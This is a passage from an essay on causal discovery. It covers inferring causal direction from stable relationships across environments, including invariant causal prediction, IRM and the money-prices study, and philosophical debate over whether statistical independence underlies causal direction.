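An accuracy of 75% would apply to a new pair only if that pair resembled those in the collection. The compilers chose pairs whose causal direction was obvious, but researchers need these methods when the direction is unclear. In 33 of the original 100 pairs, the cause is an age or a geographical position, which the other variable could not affect. With two economic indicators or two brain signals, either one might affect the other.

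Even if the accuracy carries over, other evidence can outweigh the result. Suppose a method is right 75% of the time, whichever variable is the cause, and background knowledge gives a 90% probability that Y causes X. If the method then picks X as the cause, the probability that X causes Y rises only from 10% to 25%.

Accuracy is even lower when some pairs are confounded. Suppose that one variable causes the other in half of a field's correlated pairs, and that a common cause explains the whole correlation in the rest. A method that has to name a direction for every pair, and is right on 75% of the causal pairs, would be right on only 37.5% of all pairs.

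## Direction from what stays the same when conditions change

With the methods for two variables, researchers use a single distribution to guess whether a mechanism would stay the same if the cause changed. They can check this directly if they have data from more than one environment, meaning a setting or period in which some distributions may differ. If X causes Y, then P(Y given X) should stay the same when only P(X) changes, but P(X given Y) should change.

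Suppose X is whether it rains overnight and Y is whether the grass is wet in the morning. The grass is wet after 80% of rainy nights and, because of dew, after 20% of dry ones. It rains on half the nights in spring and a fifth of the nights in summer.

| | Spring | Summer |
|---|---|---|
| P(rain) | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| P(wet grass given rain) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| P(wet grass given no rain) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| P(wet grass) | 0.5 | 0.32 |
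| P(rain given wet grass) | 0.8 | 0.5 |

In summer, rain wets the grass on 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% of nights, and dew wets it on another 0.8 × 0.2 = 16%. So half of the wet mornings follow rain, compared with 80% in spring. If wet grass were the cause, its effect on rain would have to weaken at the same time as wet mornings became rarer. Woodward uses Bayes' theorem to show that if X and Y each have two values, X makes a difference to Y, and no probability of Y given X is 0 or 1, then changing P(X) without changing P(Y given X) must also change P(X given Y).

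A second environment also reveals the causal direction in the straight-line Gaussian example, which no method could determine from one dataset. If Y = X + noise, and X and the noise each have variance 1, the best line for predicting X from Y has a slope of 0.5. If the variance of X rises to 4, this slope rises to 0.8, while the slope for predicting Y from X stays at 1.

### What has to be true of the change

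This reasoning relies on the causal assumption that the change was an intervention on one of the two variables and did not also alter the mechanism. Woodward (2022), in *Responses*, describes all such methods as combining probabilities with some causal information to reach further causal conclusions.

Suppose heavier dew in summer wets the grass after 50% of dry nights instead of 20%. Then P(wet grass given no rain) changes, and P(rain given wet grass) falls to 0.29. Because the conditional probabilities change in both directions, comparing them doesn't show which variable is the cause. A change in a confounder has a similar result. In the barometer example, if low-pressure days fell from half of all days to a fifth, the share of low readings followed by a storm would fall from 50% to 35%, and the share of storms that follow a low reading would fall from 71% to 56%.

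Selection can make the wrong direction look stable. Suppose a researcher samples spring mornings so that only 32% have wet grass. P(rain given wet grass) is still 0.8, because the researcher selected mornings only by whether the grass was wet, but P(wet grass given rain) falls from 0.8 to 0.65. Comparing this sample with the original data would suggest that wet grass causes rain. Case-control studies, which recruit people according to whether they have a disease, change the distribution in the same way.

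If the mechanism changes too, data from many environments may still reveal the direction, as long as P(X) and the mechanism change independently of each other. Brogueira and Figueiredo describe Guo and colleagues' causal de Finetti theorem, which makes this idea precise. In the wrong direction, the two parts tend to change together, as P(wet grass) and P(rain given wet grass) do in the table.

### Money and prices

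Economists have long argued about whether the amount of money in an economy determines prices or the reverse. Hoover (1991), in *The causal direction between money and prices*, used changes in government policy to study this question for the United States from 1950 to 1985. Historical records may show whether a new policy affected the process that determines money or the one that determines prices. The two possible causal directions then lead to different predictions about what will stay the same after the change.

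| Process that changed | Stable if money causes prices | Stable if prices cause money |
|---|---|---|
| Money | P(prices given money) | P(prices) |
| Prices | P(money) | P(money given prices) |

A change to a mechanism can help show causal direction if we know which mechanism changed. Hoover first looked for a period with no major policy changes, and chose 1954 to mid-1966. He fitted regressions to that period, some predicting prices and some predicting money, then extended them to earlier and later years to see when they stopped fitting.

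The government controlled wages and prices from 1951 to 1953, during the Korean War, which changed how prices were set. All four regressions that predicted prices became unstable at about the times the controls began and ended. Of the four that predicted money, measured by bank deposits, only the one that included prices but not interest rates stayed stable, apart from one borderline test. The regression that left out both was unstable. This is the pattern in the last cell of the table, and Hoover concluded that the evidence over the whole period, on balance, favoured prices as the cause of money.

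The conclusion depends on several judgements. When the regression for money included interest rates as well as prices, the coefficient on inflation shifted in 1951. Hoover preferred the version without interest rates because the government had also imposed credit controls in those years, and these controls disturbed interest rates. He also had to consider whether prices predicted money only because the central bank responded to inflation. Adding the bank's policy instruments to the regressions did not significantly improve them, which counts against that explanation.

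If people set prices by anticipating what the central bank will do, a new monetary policy can change P(prices given money) even if money causes prices. Hoover notes that in this case the only reliable sign that money causes prices is that P(money) stays the same when the price process changes.

### Invariant causal prediction

*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) turned this idea into a statistical procedure that handles many possible causes at once. A researcher chooses a target variable Y and a list of possible causes, and divides the data into environments. The researcher doesn't need to know what differs between the environments, but must assume that the differences do not act directly on Y or alter its mechanism. The basic version also assumes that no hidden confounder affects both Y and its causes.

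If so, the structural equation for Y is the same in every environment, with the same noise distribution. The procedure looks for sets of predictors that could appear in such an equation:

1. Choose a set of predictors, starting with the empty set.
2. Regress Y on them, using the data from all environments together.
3. Test whether the residuals have the same mean and variance in every environment. If not, reject the set.
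4. Repeat this for every possible set.
5. Report only the predictors that belong to every set that survived.

A slower version fits a regression in each environment and also tests whether the coefficients are the same.

For example, suppose X causes Y and Y causes Z, with Y = X + noise and Z = Y + noise. Each noise term has variance 1, and X has variance 1 in the first environment and 4 in the second. The table shows the best prediction of Y from each set, with the residual variance in brackets.

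| Predictors | First environment | Second environment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 (2) | 0 (5) | Rejected |
| X | X (1) | X (1) | Survives |
| Z | 0.67Z (0.67) | 0.83Z (0.83) | Rejected |
| X and Z | 0.5X + 0.5Z (0.5) | 0.5X + 0.5Z (0.5) | Survives |

X belongs to both surviving sets, so the procedure reports X as a cause. Z is an effect of Y, but the equation with both X and Z is stable because nothing has disturbed the mechanism from Y to Z. That equation also predicts Y best, so a researcher who chose the most accurate stable equation would wrongly count Z as a cause.

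Peters and colleagues prove that if each test has at most a 5% chance of rejecting a stable set, there is at least a 95% chance that every reported variable is a direct cause of Y. The set of all direct causes passes its test at least 95% of the time, and when it does, any variable common to all the passing sets must be a direct cause. The guarantee depends only on this one test, so testing thousands of sets does not weaken it. It also does not require faithfulness.

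The procedure achieves this by often reporting nothing. With only one environment, the empty set is stable, so no variable belongs to every stable set. Adding environments can only increase the number of direct causes the procedure could identify. In linear Gaussian systems, it can identify all of Y's direct causes if each variable other than Y has an environment with an intervention on that variable alone. In some graphs, a single intervention on the right cause is enough.

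Effects that cancel can also hide a cause. Suppose Y = A + B + noise and B = −A + noise, where A and the noise in B have the same distribution with mean 0. Fixing either A or B at 0 leaves the distribution of Y unchanged, so the empty set passes the invariance test and the procedure reports no causes. In this example the procedure misses both causes but names no false ones, whereas the PC algorithm can infer a wrong graph when effects cancel.

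If the assumptions are false, the procedure may reject every set and again report no causes. A wrong set may also survive. Peters and colleagues prove that, under some further assumptions, the reported variables are then still direct or indirect causes of Y.

In simulations of 100 kinds of linear system, invariant causal prediction reported a false cause in no more than about 5% of datasets, as intended, while every other method tested had an error rate of 40% or more in some systems. But LiNGAM was best at finding the exact set of causes in 54 of the 100 kinds of system, and invariant causal prediction was best in only 23. Invariant causal prediction therefore suits researchers who would rather miss a cause than report a false one.

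Environments can also be groups within observational data. Peters and colleagues studied which of 4,739 American pupils later earned a college degree, and grouped the pupils by whether they lived within 10 miles of a four-year college. Of the 8,192 possible sets of predictors, 1,565 passed the invariance test. Only two predictors had a clear effect at the 90% level. High test scores made a degree more likely, and having a father without a degree made it less likely. These findings are plausible, but nobody knows the true causes well enough to check them.

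The variable used to divide the data must not be an effect of the target. Dividing the pupils by their income at age 40, for example, could create the same selection problem as sampling mornings by whether the grass is wet.

### A test on yeast genes

Gene experiments allow a better check. Peters and colleagues used measurements of the activity of 6,170 genes in 160 samples of ordinary yeast and 1,479 strains that each lacked one gene. They treated the ordinary yeast as one environment and the strains with deletions as the other. To predict whether gene A affects gene B, they left out the strain without A, then used it to check the prediction. They counted a prediction as correct if deleting A pushed the activity of B into the top or bottom 1% of its usual range. About 9% of randomly chosen pairs would meet this standard.

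The procedure found eight pairs that could be checked, and six were correct. The table compares this result with the eight highest-ranked pairs from other methods.

| Method | Correct out of 8 |
|---|---|
| Invariant causal prediction | 6 |
| A method based on the PC algorithm | 2 |
| A graph search that uses the deletions | 2 |
| Correlation in ordinary yeast | 1 |
| Correlation in all the data | 2 |

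Random guessing would get more than four right less than 0.1% of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But the procedure named only eight of about nine million possible pairs. When the researchers relaxed a requirement that the model fit the data well, it named 21 pairs, of which 9 were correct. This is still far better than chance, but most of the predictions were wrong despite the strict formal error limit. That limit holds only if the model's assumptions are true, and Peters and colleagues thought that hidden variables and nonlinear effects probably violated them.

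### Learning stable features

Invariant causal prediction starts with a list of meaningful variables. In an image, the inputs are pixels, and no single pixel has a stable relationship with what the image shows. A neural network therefore has to learn its features while determining which ones are stable.

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) proposed a way to do this in *Invariant Risk Minimization*. Their method, IRM, divides a network into a part Φ that turns an input into features and a final classifier w that predicts the label from those features. Let Rₑ be the average error in environment e. IRM tries to

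minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ), where w must be the best possible classifier on top of Φ in every environment.

Ordinary training minimises the total error without this condition. The condition is too hard to enforce exactly in practice, so IRM adds a penalty to the total error instead. It multiplies the network's output by a number w, fixed at 1, and penalises the squared slope of each environment's error with respect to w. The penalty is zero when slightly scaling the output up or down would not reduce the error in any environment.

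The researchers tested IRM on images of handwritten digits. The label was 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9. They flipped a random quarter of the labels, so a classifier that uses only shape can be right at most 75% of the time. They then coloured each digit red or green based on its label, but the colour did not match the label for 20% of images in one training environment, 10% in the other, and 90% in the test environment.

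| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87% | 17% |
| IRM | 71% | 67% |
| Best possible using shape alone | 75% | 75% |

Ordinary training relied on colour, which was the better predictor of the label in both training environments. IRM made little use of colour, because the relationship between colour and label differed between the two environments.

IRM and invariant causal prediction treat stable effects differently. In the example with X, Y and Z, a network could use the feature 0.5X + 0.5Z, which satisfies IRM's condition in both environments and has half the squared error of X alone, so IRM would select it over X. Because IRM selects the most accurate stable prediction, it would discard an effect only if the mechanism producing it varies between the training environments.

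Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021) identified more serious problems with IRM in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*. They studied a model in which some features have a stable relationship with the label and others have a relationship that varies between environments. For linear classifiers, IRM finds the best classifier that ignores the unstable features if the training environments are varied enough and outnumber the dimensions of those features. With fewer environments, some classifier that uses the unstable features also satisfies IRM's condition and has a lower error. Researchers working with images may have only a few environments and a great many unstable features.

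They proved that a nonlinear network can nearly satisfy IRM's penalty and still fail badly in a new environment. Such a network uses the stable features on almost all inputs like those in training, but the unstable ones elsewhere. The penalty depends only on the training data, so it hardly restricts what the network does with very different inputs, where IRM was meant to help.

IRM has also barely improved accuracy on more realistic tasks. *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (2024) tests methods on Wilds, a benchmark of real changes in setting, and finds that most existing methods, including IRM, do about as well as ordinary training. The paper's own method, also based on causal ideas, improved on ordinary training for almost all the datasets, so the results do not rule out every causal approach.

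### Whether causes predict better in new settings

*Causal Regularization* (2019) notes a growing belief that models need to be causal to work in new settings. Some medical researchers have chosen predictors on this basis. *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (2024) describes Piccininni's 2020 proposal to predict an outcome only from its direct causes, and a proposal by Lemmon and colleagues that also allows its direct effects as predictors.

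In *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) studied this question on 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset covered several domains, so they could train a model in one and test it in another. For each task, they selected the features that causally influence the target and compared models using only these with models using every feature.

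Nastl and Hardt found that models using every feature were more accurate than models restricted to causes in all 16 tasks, both in the original domain and in the new one. The models restricted to causes also lost at least as much accuracy when they moved to the new domain. Methods designed to learn causal predictors did no better than ordinary models trained on the selected causes, and algorithms for finding the causes either failed to run or chose variables that predicted no better. The results held when the researchers allowed for mistakes in classifying the features.

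The example with X, Y and Z shows why the first result holds. Predicting Y from its cause X gives an average squared error of 1, and adding its effect Z reduces this to 0.5. If Z becomes noisier in a new environment, the combined prediction is still better unless the variance of the noise in Z more than triples. Using only causes protects against large changes in the other mechanisms but discards useful information when changes are moderate.

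The second result is more damaging because, in theory, a model that uses all the direct causes should lose no accuracy when only other mechanisms change. Either the datasets lacked important causes, or the mechanism that determines the target differed between domains. For example, education may raise income more in one region than another.

A reply, *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025), points out that the relationship between several of the causal features and the target varied across domains, while some non-causal features had a stable relationship with it. It argues that the study therefore shows that the theory's assumptions failed in these datasets, and that the researchers should have checked each feature's stability before including it.

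This is a fair defence of the theory, which promised stability only when the mechanism for the target stays the same. But it gives little support to the practical advice to prefer causes. Someone with enough domains to check which features are stable can select those without knowing whether they are causes. The check is impossible with only one domain, and Nastl and Hardt's evidence suggests that using every feature would then usually work better.

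### What a stable feature represents

If a network's feature predicts the label equally well in several environments, the prediction probably does not depend on a correlation that varies between them. For example, a classifier trained on photographs of wolves and huskies in many kinds of scenery would be less likely to rely on snow, and might use muzzle shape instead. Muzzle shape would be a better feature, but it is still an effect of the animal's species, as feather colour is in the blue jay example. It is stable because the mechanism by which species determines anatomy does not depend on the photograph's location.

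In the experiment with coloured digits, the label was computed from the digit, so the digit was a cause of the label. In handwriting, the causal direction is reversed: when a person writes a 7, the number they have in mind causes the shape on the page. A network that learns to recognise the shape may have the same stable feature in both cases.

A learned feature may also combine several variables. The feature 0.5X + 0.5Z predicts Y equally well in both environments, but X is a cause of Y and Z is an effect. An intervention that raised Z by 2 would raise the feature by 1 and leave Y unchanged, while one that raised X by 1 would raise both the feature and Y by 1. Data from the two environments cannot reveal this difference because the mechanism for Z is the same in both.

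Nor does stability show that a feature is an internal cause, since the later layers of the network may ignore it.

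## The objection that the link between independence and direction is contingent

It is logically possible for two causally unconnected variables to be correlated, or for a cause to carry information about its mechanism. CSI and VRI exclude these possibilities only as contingent facts about our world, and such facts can have exceptions. If the pattern of independence does not always match the causal direction, independence may be only evidence of direction, and something else must make one variable the cause and the other the effect. In 2022, the journal *Theoria* published Woodward's article on flagpoles with several commentaries and his replies, and much of the exchange concerns this objection.

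### Worldly infrastructure

Woodward calls CSI and VRI part of the "worldly infrastructure" of causal reasoning, meaning ordinary facts about the world that explain why people can infer causes successfully. Philosophers often treat a sign of causal direction either as a useful rule of thumb or as what direction consists in, but Woodward thinks CSI and VRI are neither.

A mercury thermometer is a rough comparison. It works because mercury expands steadily as it warms. Mercury could have behaved differently, and temperature is not the same thing as the expansion of mercury, but nobody can explain why the thermometer works without mentioning that expansion.

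Woodward gives an example from experiments. Suppose that whenever a doctor gave a patient a drug, some hidden common cause had fixed both the doctor's choice and the patient's recovery. The drug would seem to work even if it did nothing. If every experiment were like this, nobody could learn about causes by experimenting. We assume that some are not, and Woodward counts the possibility of genuine interventions as another piece of infrastructure.

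He says that CSI holds widely, if not universally, and he does not apply it to imaginary universes that contain only two particles. He also treats it as advice for building models. If a model's starting conditions are correlated, we should look for causes that the model leaves out, or try describing the system with different variables.

Woodward wants this account to answer Hempel, who thought that only human interests favour explaining the shadow by the pole rather than the reverse. Woodward argues that if reliable procedures can find causal direction from facts unrelated to human psychology, we don't need psychology to explain that direction.

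### Evidence for direction and its basis

Elliott and Lange, in *Running it up the flagpole to see if anyone salutes*, accept that statistical independence may be excellent evidence of causal direction, but doubt that it makes causal direction what it is. Most of us first learned from our parents that fire causes smoke. Their word was good evidence, but nobody thinks that fire causes smoke because parents say so. Woodward denies that CSI and VRI are superficial symptoms of this kind, and Elliott and Lange ask what makes them different from parents' testimony.

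In one answer, *On the unity between observational and experimental causal discovery* (Jiji Zhang, 2022) argues that methods such as Woodward's principle P detect interventions that took place without a human carrying them out, such as the sun's movement in the flagpole example. On his view, exogenous variation is what matters. X varies exogenously with respect to Y if the changes in X do not come from Y and do not coincide with changes in Y's other causes. Even a random change with no cause would count.

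On this view, observational data and experiments provide the same kind of evidence. An experimenter knows where the intervention is, while someone with only observations has to infer it. Testimony is different, because parents can reliably report that fire causes smoke only if someone learned it without relying on testimony.

This is a good reason to think that independence is more than a superficial symptom of causal direction. But it does not show that independence is the basis of that direction. Experimental results are also excellent evidence of causal direction, but the direction does not depend on them, since fire caused smoke long before anyone ran an experiment.

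Elliott and Lange draw the same distinction with a non-causal example from Woodward's article. In the 18th century, nobody could walk across all seven bridges of Königsberg exactly once. Leonhard Euler showed that such a walk is possible only if at most two of the land areas have an odd number of bridges, and in Königsberg all four did. The layout explains why the walk was impossible, but the impossibility of the walk does not explain the layout. Woodward reasons that the builders' decisions already explain the layout, so a second explanation would be redundant.

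Elliott and Lange reply that this may justify our belief about the direction of explanation without making the belief true. They add that the builders' decisions also explain why the walk was impossible, so by the same reasoning Euler's explanation would be redundant too. This point is strong because it suggests that redundancy does not even reliably indicate the direction.

### No causes in, no causes out

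Data record what happened, while a causal claim concerns what would happen under an intervention. Elliott and Lange point out that an empiricist will ask how data can be evidence for a causal claim. They compare this to the old problem of how the past can be evidence for the future.

Woodward agrees that nobody can infer causes from frequencies alone. He says we need to know how the data were collected to infer probabilities from frequencies. For example, if half the balls drawn from an urn are white, this supports a probability of one half for the next draw only if the draws are random and each ball goes back into the urn. He says we also need causal assumptions to infer causes from probabilities, and he quotes the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's slogan, "no causes in, no causes out".

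For example, someone using the additive noise method assumes that X and Y have no common cause, that one of them causes the other, and that the noise in the true direction is additive and independent of the cause. If the data show independent noise only in the direction from X to Y, it follows that X causes Y. This inference relies on substantial assumptions about causes as well as the pattern of independence in the data.

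This explains how a causal conclusion can follow, but it will not satisfy an empiricist who doubts the assumptions. The same doubt applies to randomized experiments, though. A researcher who tosses a coin to decide which patients get a drug also assumes that the coin toss affects recovery only through the drug. So the empiricist's challenge gives no special reason to distrust inferences from independence.

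### Exploded flagpoles

Suppose someone blows up flagpoles over the course of a day and, by coincidence, the heights of the poles we observe are correlated with the sun's angle. The poles would still cause their shadows. Elliott and Lange conclude that the causal direction in this case cannot depend on height and angle being independent, which suggests that it does not in ordinary cases either.

Woodward replies that CSI is about probabilities, not frequencies in a particular sample. A fair coin can land heads ten times in a row even though the tosses are independent. If the correlation between height and angle is really a coincidence, the two variables are independent and CSI holds. They would be dependent if, for example, the bomber started with the tallest poles in the morning and worked down, but then the correlation would not be a coincidence. The time of day would affect both the heights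 and the angle, and CSI allows a common cause to produce a correlation.

Coincidences of this kind are common only in small samples. Suppose we observe two short poles and two tall ones, each with the sun equally likely to be at 30 or 60 degrees. The chance that the sun is at one angle for both short poles and at the other for both tall poles is 1 in 8. With ten of each, the chance is about 1 in 500,000.

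Woodward's reply succeeds, because the example refutes those who identify causal direction with the frequencies in a sample, and he does not. Elliott and Lange anticipated this reply and have another example that does not depend on luck.

### P-ons and q-ons

Imagine a world with two kinds of particle, p-ons and q-ons. Every ten seconds, a p-on may come into existence at one place and a q-on at another. Separate laws of nature set the two chances for each interval, and these chances rise and fall together. The two events have no causal connection, but they are statistically dependent, so CSI is false in this world. Each particle still affects the paths of nearby particles, and Elliott and Lange think the direction of these effects is unchanged.

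Suppose that both chances are 90% in odd-numbered intervals and 10% in even-numbered ones. If we pick an interval at random, each particle appears half the time, but both appear together 41% of the time instead of the 25% we would expect if they were independent. Now suppose that a q-on always deflects a certain passing particle and that nothing else, including a p-on, deflects it. The passing particle is deflected in 82% of intervals with a p-on and in 18% of intervals without one. A researcher who relied on CSI would wrongly infer that p-ons and deflections are causally connected. Even so, it still seems right to say that q-ons cause deflections and that deflections do not cause q-ons.

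Elliott and Lange credit this example to the philosopher Elliott Sober, who pointed out in 2001 that sea levels in Venice and bread prices in Britain had both been rising for a long time. The two are correlated because a year with a high sea level is probably a late one, when bread is probably expensive. But neither causes the other, and it is hard to believe they have a common cause.

Papineau replies that this is a correlation between two features of years, and that no laws connect those features within a year. The existing equations connect this year's bread price to last year's, and this year's sea level to last year's. He concludes that such correlations are not evidence of a causal link. In his view, the principle that correlated variables must be causally connected applies only to variables in the right kind of system of laws. This restriction protects the principle, but researchers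 cannot tell from a correlation alone whether the variables belong to such a system.

Woodward's point about sampling suggests another reply. Suppose that each year the sea rises by 1 or 3 millimetres and the price of bread rises by 1 or 3 pence, depending on two separate coin tosses. After a century, the sea has risen by about 200 millimetres and the price of bread by about 200 pence. If we could run history many times and look only at the hundredth year, sea level and bread price would be independent. The correlation appears because we have one history and treat its years as random draws from a single distribution. Economists often avoid the problem by comparing changes from year to year, which are independent in this example.

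The same reply works for p-ons and q-ons with the numbers I have filled in, because the two particles appear independently within any one interval.

 

A small change to the law would avoid this reply. Suppose that in every interval there is a 50% chance that both particles appear and a 50% chance that neither does. The particles are then dependent within each interval, however we sample them. Similarly, in the actual world, measurements on two entangled quantum particles can be correlated even when the particles are far apart. As Papineau explains, the physicist John Bell proved that no state of their shared source could account for these correlations the way air pressure accounts for barometer readings and storms. This seems to violate the Causal Markov condition, though it does not clearly violate the weaker CSI, since the particles do have a common source.

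So exceptions to CSI are at least conceivable, and causal direction could probably survive a single one. Woodward can accept this, since he never said that CSI holds everywhere or is the only guide to direction. The example does not show whether direction would survive in a world where such principles failed everywhere.

### If the principles are not necessary

Elliott and Lange also present a dilemma about whether CSI and VRI hold in every possible world that contains causes. Woodward has not shown that they do, and the p-on world suggests that they do not. If they do not, some worlds have causal direction without CSI and VRI, and something else must provide it there. Elliott and Lange ask why the same thing does not provide it in our world too. They add that if the principles are not part of what causation is, we have no explanation of why they hold in our world.

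Woodward accepts that the principles are contingent and gives three main answers.

- **Contingent facts can explain success.** If CSI is true of some set of systems, people can use it for those systems, and its truth explains why their inferences succeed.
- **Causal concepts may not apply everywhere.** People developed them in a world with this infrastructure. In a world without any of it, either all causal claims are false or there is no fact about which are true. He compares thought experiments in which one mind splits into two bodies. Our idea of personal identity may give no answer, because it developed in a world where this does not happen.
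- **Intuitions about distant worlds are weak evidence.** If we can imagine unconnected variables that are dependent, we can also imagine a world in which Y changes by pure coincidence whenever someone intervenes on X. By that standard, causation would have no necessary connection with intervention, probability or almost anything else.

The dilemma has a weak step, because causal direction could depend on CSI and VRI in our world even if it had a different basis in another. Similarly, a stove can heat one house even if the sun heats another. But listing sources of heat does not explain what heat is, and Elliott and Lange can fairly ask what causal direction is in all the worlds that have it.

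Woodward's answer would be that X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. Elliott and Lange suggest that an interventionist should then look for the basis of direction in whatever makes such claims true, rather than in patterns of independence. This part of their argument succeeds, but it is less damaging than it sounds, because Woodward never claimed that direction consists in CSI and VRI. He doubts that direction consists in anything the way gold consists of a certain kind of atom.

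Woodward also concedes a point that helps their case. In the gas example, the causal direction depends on whether the container is rigid or has a movable piston. Another commentator, Fernanda Samaniego, observed that no similar change seems to reverse the direction between a pole and its shadow. Woodward thinks she is probably right. Someone could build a sensor that measures the shadow and tilts the pole, but that would be a different system. In the usual case the direction may come from the law alone, although he thinks it still matters that the manufacturer fixes the pole's height.

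### A world in which eggs unscramble

Williams (2022), in *The fate of causal structure under time reversal*, describes a world in which the infrastructure fails almost completely. In our world, the entropy of an isolated system almost always increases. Entropy roughly measures how many arrangements of a system's particles would give it the same large-scale properties, such as temperature and pressure. Cream, for example, mixes into coffee and does not separate out again. In Williams's world the reverse happens, so cream separates from coffee and fried eggs return to their shells.

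The laws of classical mechanics allow this, but only if the particles start in an extremely special arrangement. Particles that have never interacted must have correlated positions and speeds, which violates CSI. The correlations must also match the exact forces between the particles, which violates VRI because the starting conditions then carry information about the laws. Our universe probably had a special beginning too, with very low entropy, but almost any low-entropy arrangement would have led to increasing entropy under many different laws.

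A world with decreasing entropy is also fragile. If someone opened a window, the air molecules would miss some of the collisions that keep entropy decreasing, and entropy would start to increase nearby. The disturbance would spread until the whole world behaved like ours. Williams argues that nobody could intervene locally in such a world without ending its decrease in entropy. He concludes that either it contains no causal relations or we cannot judge whether it does. He prefers the second option, while Woodward finds both acceptable.

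The argument for the more cautious conclusion is convincing, but the claim that such a world contains no causes is harder to defend. On Woodward's definition, opening the window would seem to count as a cause, because it would change a great deal, even if it also ended the reversal. Someone who thinks causation is a transfer of energy could also say that causation exists in this world but runs in the opposite direction.

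This example is better evidence than the p-on world about whether causal direction needs the infrastructure, because the failure is widespread and Williams works out its consequences from physics. It supports Woodward's view that our causal concepts depend on contingent facts, but it does not show that direction consists in those facts.

### Direction as a matter of independent influences

Papineau wants a deeper explanation than Woodward's. An intervention is itself a kind of cause, so defining causation in terms of interventions cannot fully explain how people infer causes from correlations. In *The Statistical Nature of Causation*, Papineau (2022) proposes to define causation without causal terms, an idea he traces to the economist Herbert Simon in the 1950s.

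In the version from 2025, X causes Y if and only if X is an ancestor of Y in an ordered system of deterministic laws whose noise terms are independent of each other. X is an ancestor of Y if it appears in the equation that determines Y, or in the equation for another of Y's ancestors. The order is that of the equations, not of time. Suppose that weight and anxiety both raise blood pressure:

- Weight = N₁
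- Anxiety = N₂
- Blood pressure = Weight + Anxiety + N₃

N₁, N₂ and N₃ are independent. We can rearrange these equations so that blood pressure comes first:

- Blood pressure = N₁ + N₂ + N₃
- Weight = Blood pressure − (N₂ + N₃)
- Anxiety = Blood pressure − (N₁ + N₃)

Both sets of equations are true of the same people, but the noise terms in the second set share parts, so they are dependent. According to Papineau, this dependence is what makes weight and anxiety the causes.

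On this theory, CSI follows from what causation is, because variables that depend on entirely separate noise terms must be independent. Faithfulness does not follow, because two effects may happen to cancel. Papineau considers it an advantage that his theory allows this. He had earlier tried to reduce causation directly to correlations, but gave up partly because of such cases.

Papineau therefore rejects Elliott and Lange's assumption that worlds without the right statistical structure can still contain causes. Some philosophers say they can imagine a world that contains only two hard particles, one of which hits the other and makes it move. Papineau replies that we may be able to conceive of this as causation, but that causation is impossible in such a world. Woodward declines to say anything about such a world. Papineau's answer is more definite, but it implies that the collision would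 fail to be a cause merely because nothing else existed.

The main difficulty is that independent noise does not always determine a single causal order. In the straight-line Gaussian example, equations with independent noise exist in both directions, and the percentile construction provides such equations for any two variables. Papineau would exclude these unwanted systems because they are not genuine laws, because they do not fit into larger systems with more variables, or because they ignore the difference between large-scale and microscopic quantities. His account relies heavily on these exclusions, so unless he can explain what a genuine law is without mentioning causes, he has not fully reduced causation to something non-causal.

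He also tries to explain why the noise terms are independent. Microscopic processes exert countless small, random influences on large-scale events. Physicists make a similar assumption when they explain why heat flows from hot things to cold ones by combining deterministic laws with statistically independent microscopic starting conditions. Since such processes occur everywhere, Papineau infers that independent influences do too. This partly answers Elliott and Lange's question about why CSI holds. It connects causal direction to another widespread asymmetry, but leaves open why the microscopic conditions are independent.

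Quantum mechanics also complicates the theory, which assumes deterministic laws. Papineau thinks that correlations like those Bell studied appear between entangled particles only under carefully controlled conditions, and that everyday systems therefore behave as if their laws were deterministic.

### Hausman's independent sources of variation

In *Causal Asymmetries* (1998), the philosopher Daniel Hausman also connected direction to independence. The basic idea is that an effect has some source of variation that is independent of its cause. Papineau adapts this into an explicit definition, under which X causes Y if and only if:

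- X is correlated with Y,
- any other variable correlated with X is also correlated with Y, and
- at least one variable is correlated with Y but not with X.

The sun's angle is correlated with the length of a shadow but not with the height of the pole, so the shadow cannot cause the height. The same test shows that two effects of a common cause do not cause each other, if each has its own source of variation. For example, a barometer may stick, which affects its readings but not the storms.

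Hausman did not state his own analysis in terms of correlations, because effects can cancel. In the earlier example of this, Y causes Z, and X is correlated with Y but not with Z, so the definition wrongly implies that Y does not cause Z.

The definition also requires every effect to have an independent source of variation, and Papineau treats whether this holds as an empirical question. So even this analysis, which would make the link between independence and direction a matter of definition, relies on a contingent fact.

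### The standpoint of agents

Other philosophers trace causal direction to the people who use causal concepts. *Causation, Intervention and Agency* (Price 2014) defends the view that causation is a secondary quality, as colour is usually said to be. Many philosophers think colour depends partly on the observer. Price, who developed the view with Peter Menzies in the 1990s, argues that it is closer to Woodward's than Woodward believes, though he accepts that it lacks some elements that Woodward rightly stresses.

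Price's reason concerns our position in time as agents who deliberate about the future and remember the past. In *The practical arrow*, Price argues that physics alone cannot explain why we cannot affect the past, and that the explanation must also mention our orientation in time. According to Williams, Price wrote in 2007 that intelligent creatures in a region of decreasing entropy would experience time in reverse, and that causes would run in the opposite direction for them. Williams objects that Price assumes such a region would need no more fine-tuning than ours. It would need much more, as the unscrambling eggs show.

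Woodward finds it hard to see how our perspective could be central if we infer causal direction from objective patterns. Elliott and Lange reply that Price can accept all these patterns, and they seem right. An instrument that measures reflected light can sort red tiles from green ones without human help, but this does not settle whether redness depends partly on human eyes. Woodward's argument works better against Hempel, who, as Woodward reads him, appealed to human interests because he could find no objective difference between the two directions.

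Papineau has a different objection to theories that start from agency. Suppose that a gene caused both smoking and cancer, and smoking itself were harmless. Smoking would still be a good predictor of cancer, but quitting would not lower the risk of cancer. An agent therefore needs to know which correlations are causal in order to know which should guide a choice. Papineau concludes that we should explain rational action in terms of causation, rather than causation in terms of rational action. This is a serious problem for any theory that defines causes by what it is rational to do, but not for the weaker claim that our temporal perspective affects which direction we call causal.

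### Whether the methods can still be trusted

Someone who only wants to know whether X causes Y doesn't need to settle what causal direction is, just as people could use thermometers before anyone knew what temperature was. CSI and VRI only need to hold in the systems researchers study, not in every possible world. Woodward notes that we can check the methods by proving that they work under stated conditions and by testing them on pairs of variables whose causal direction we already know. The best two-variable methods get about three-quarters of such pairs right, and their errors matter far more to users than p-ons do.

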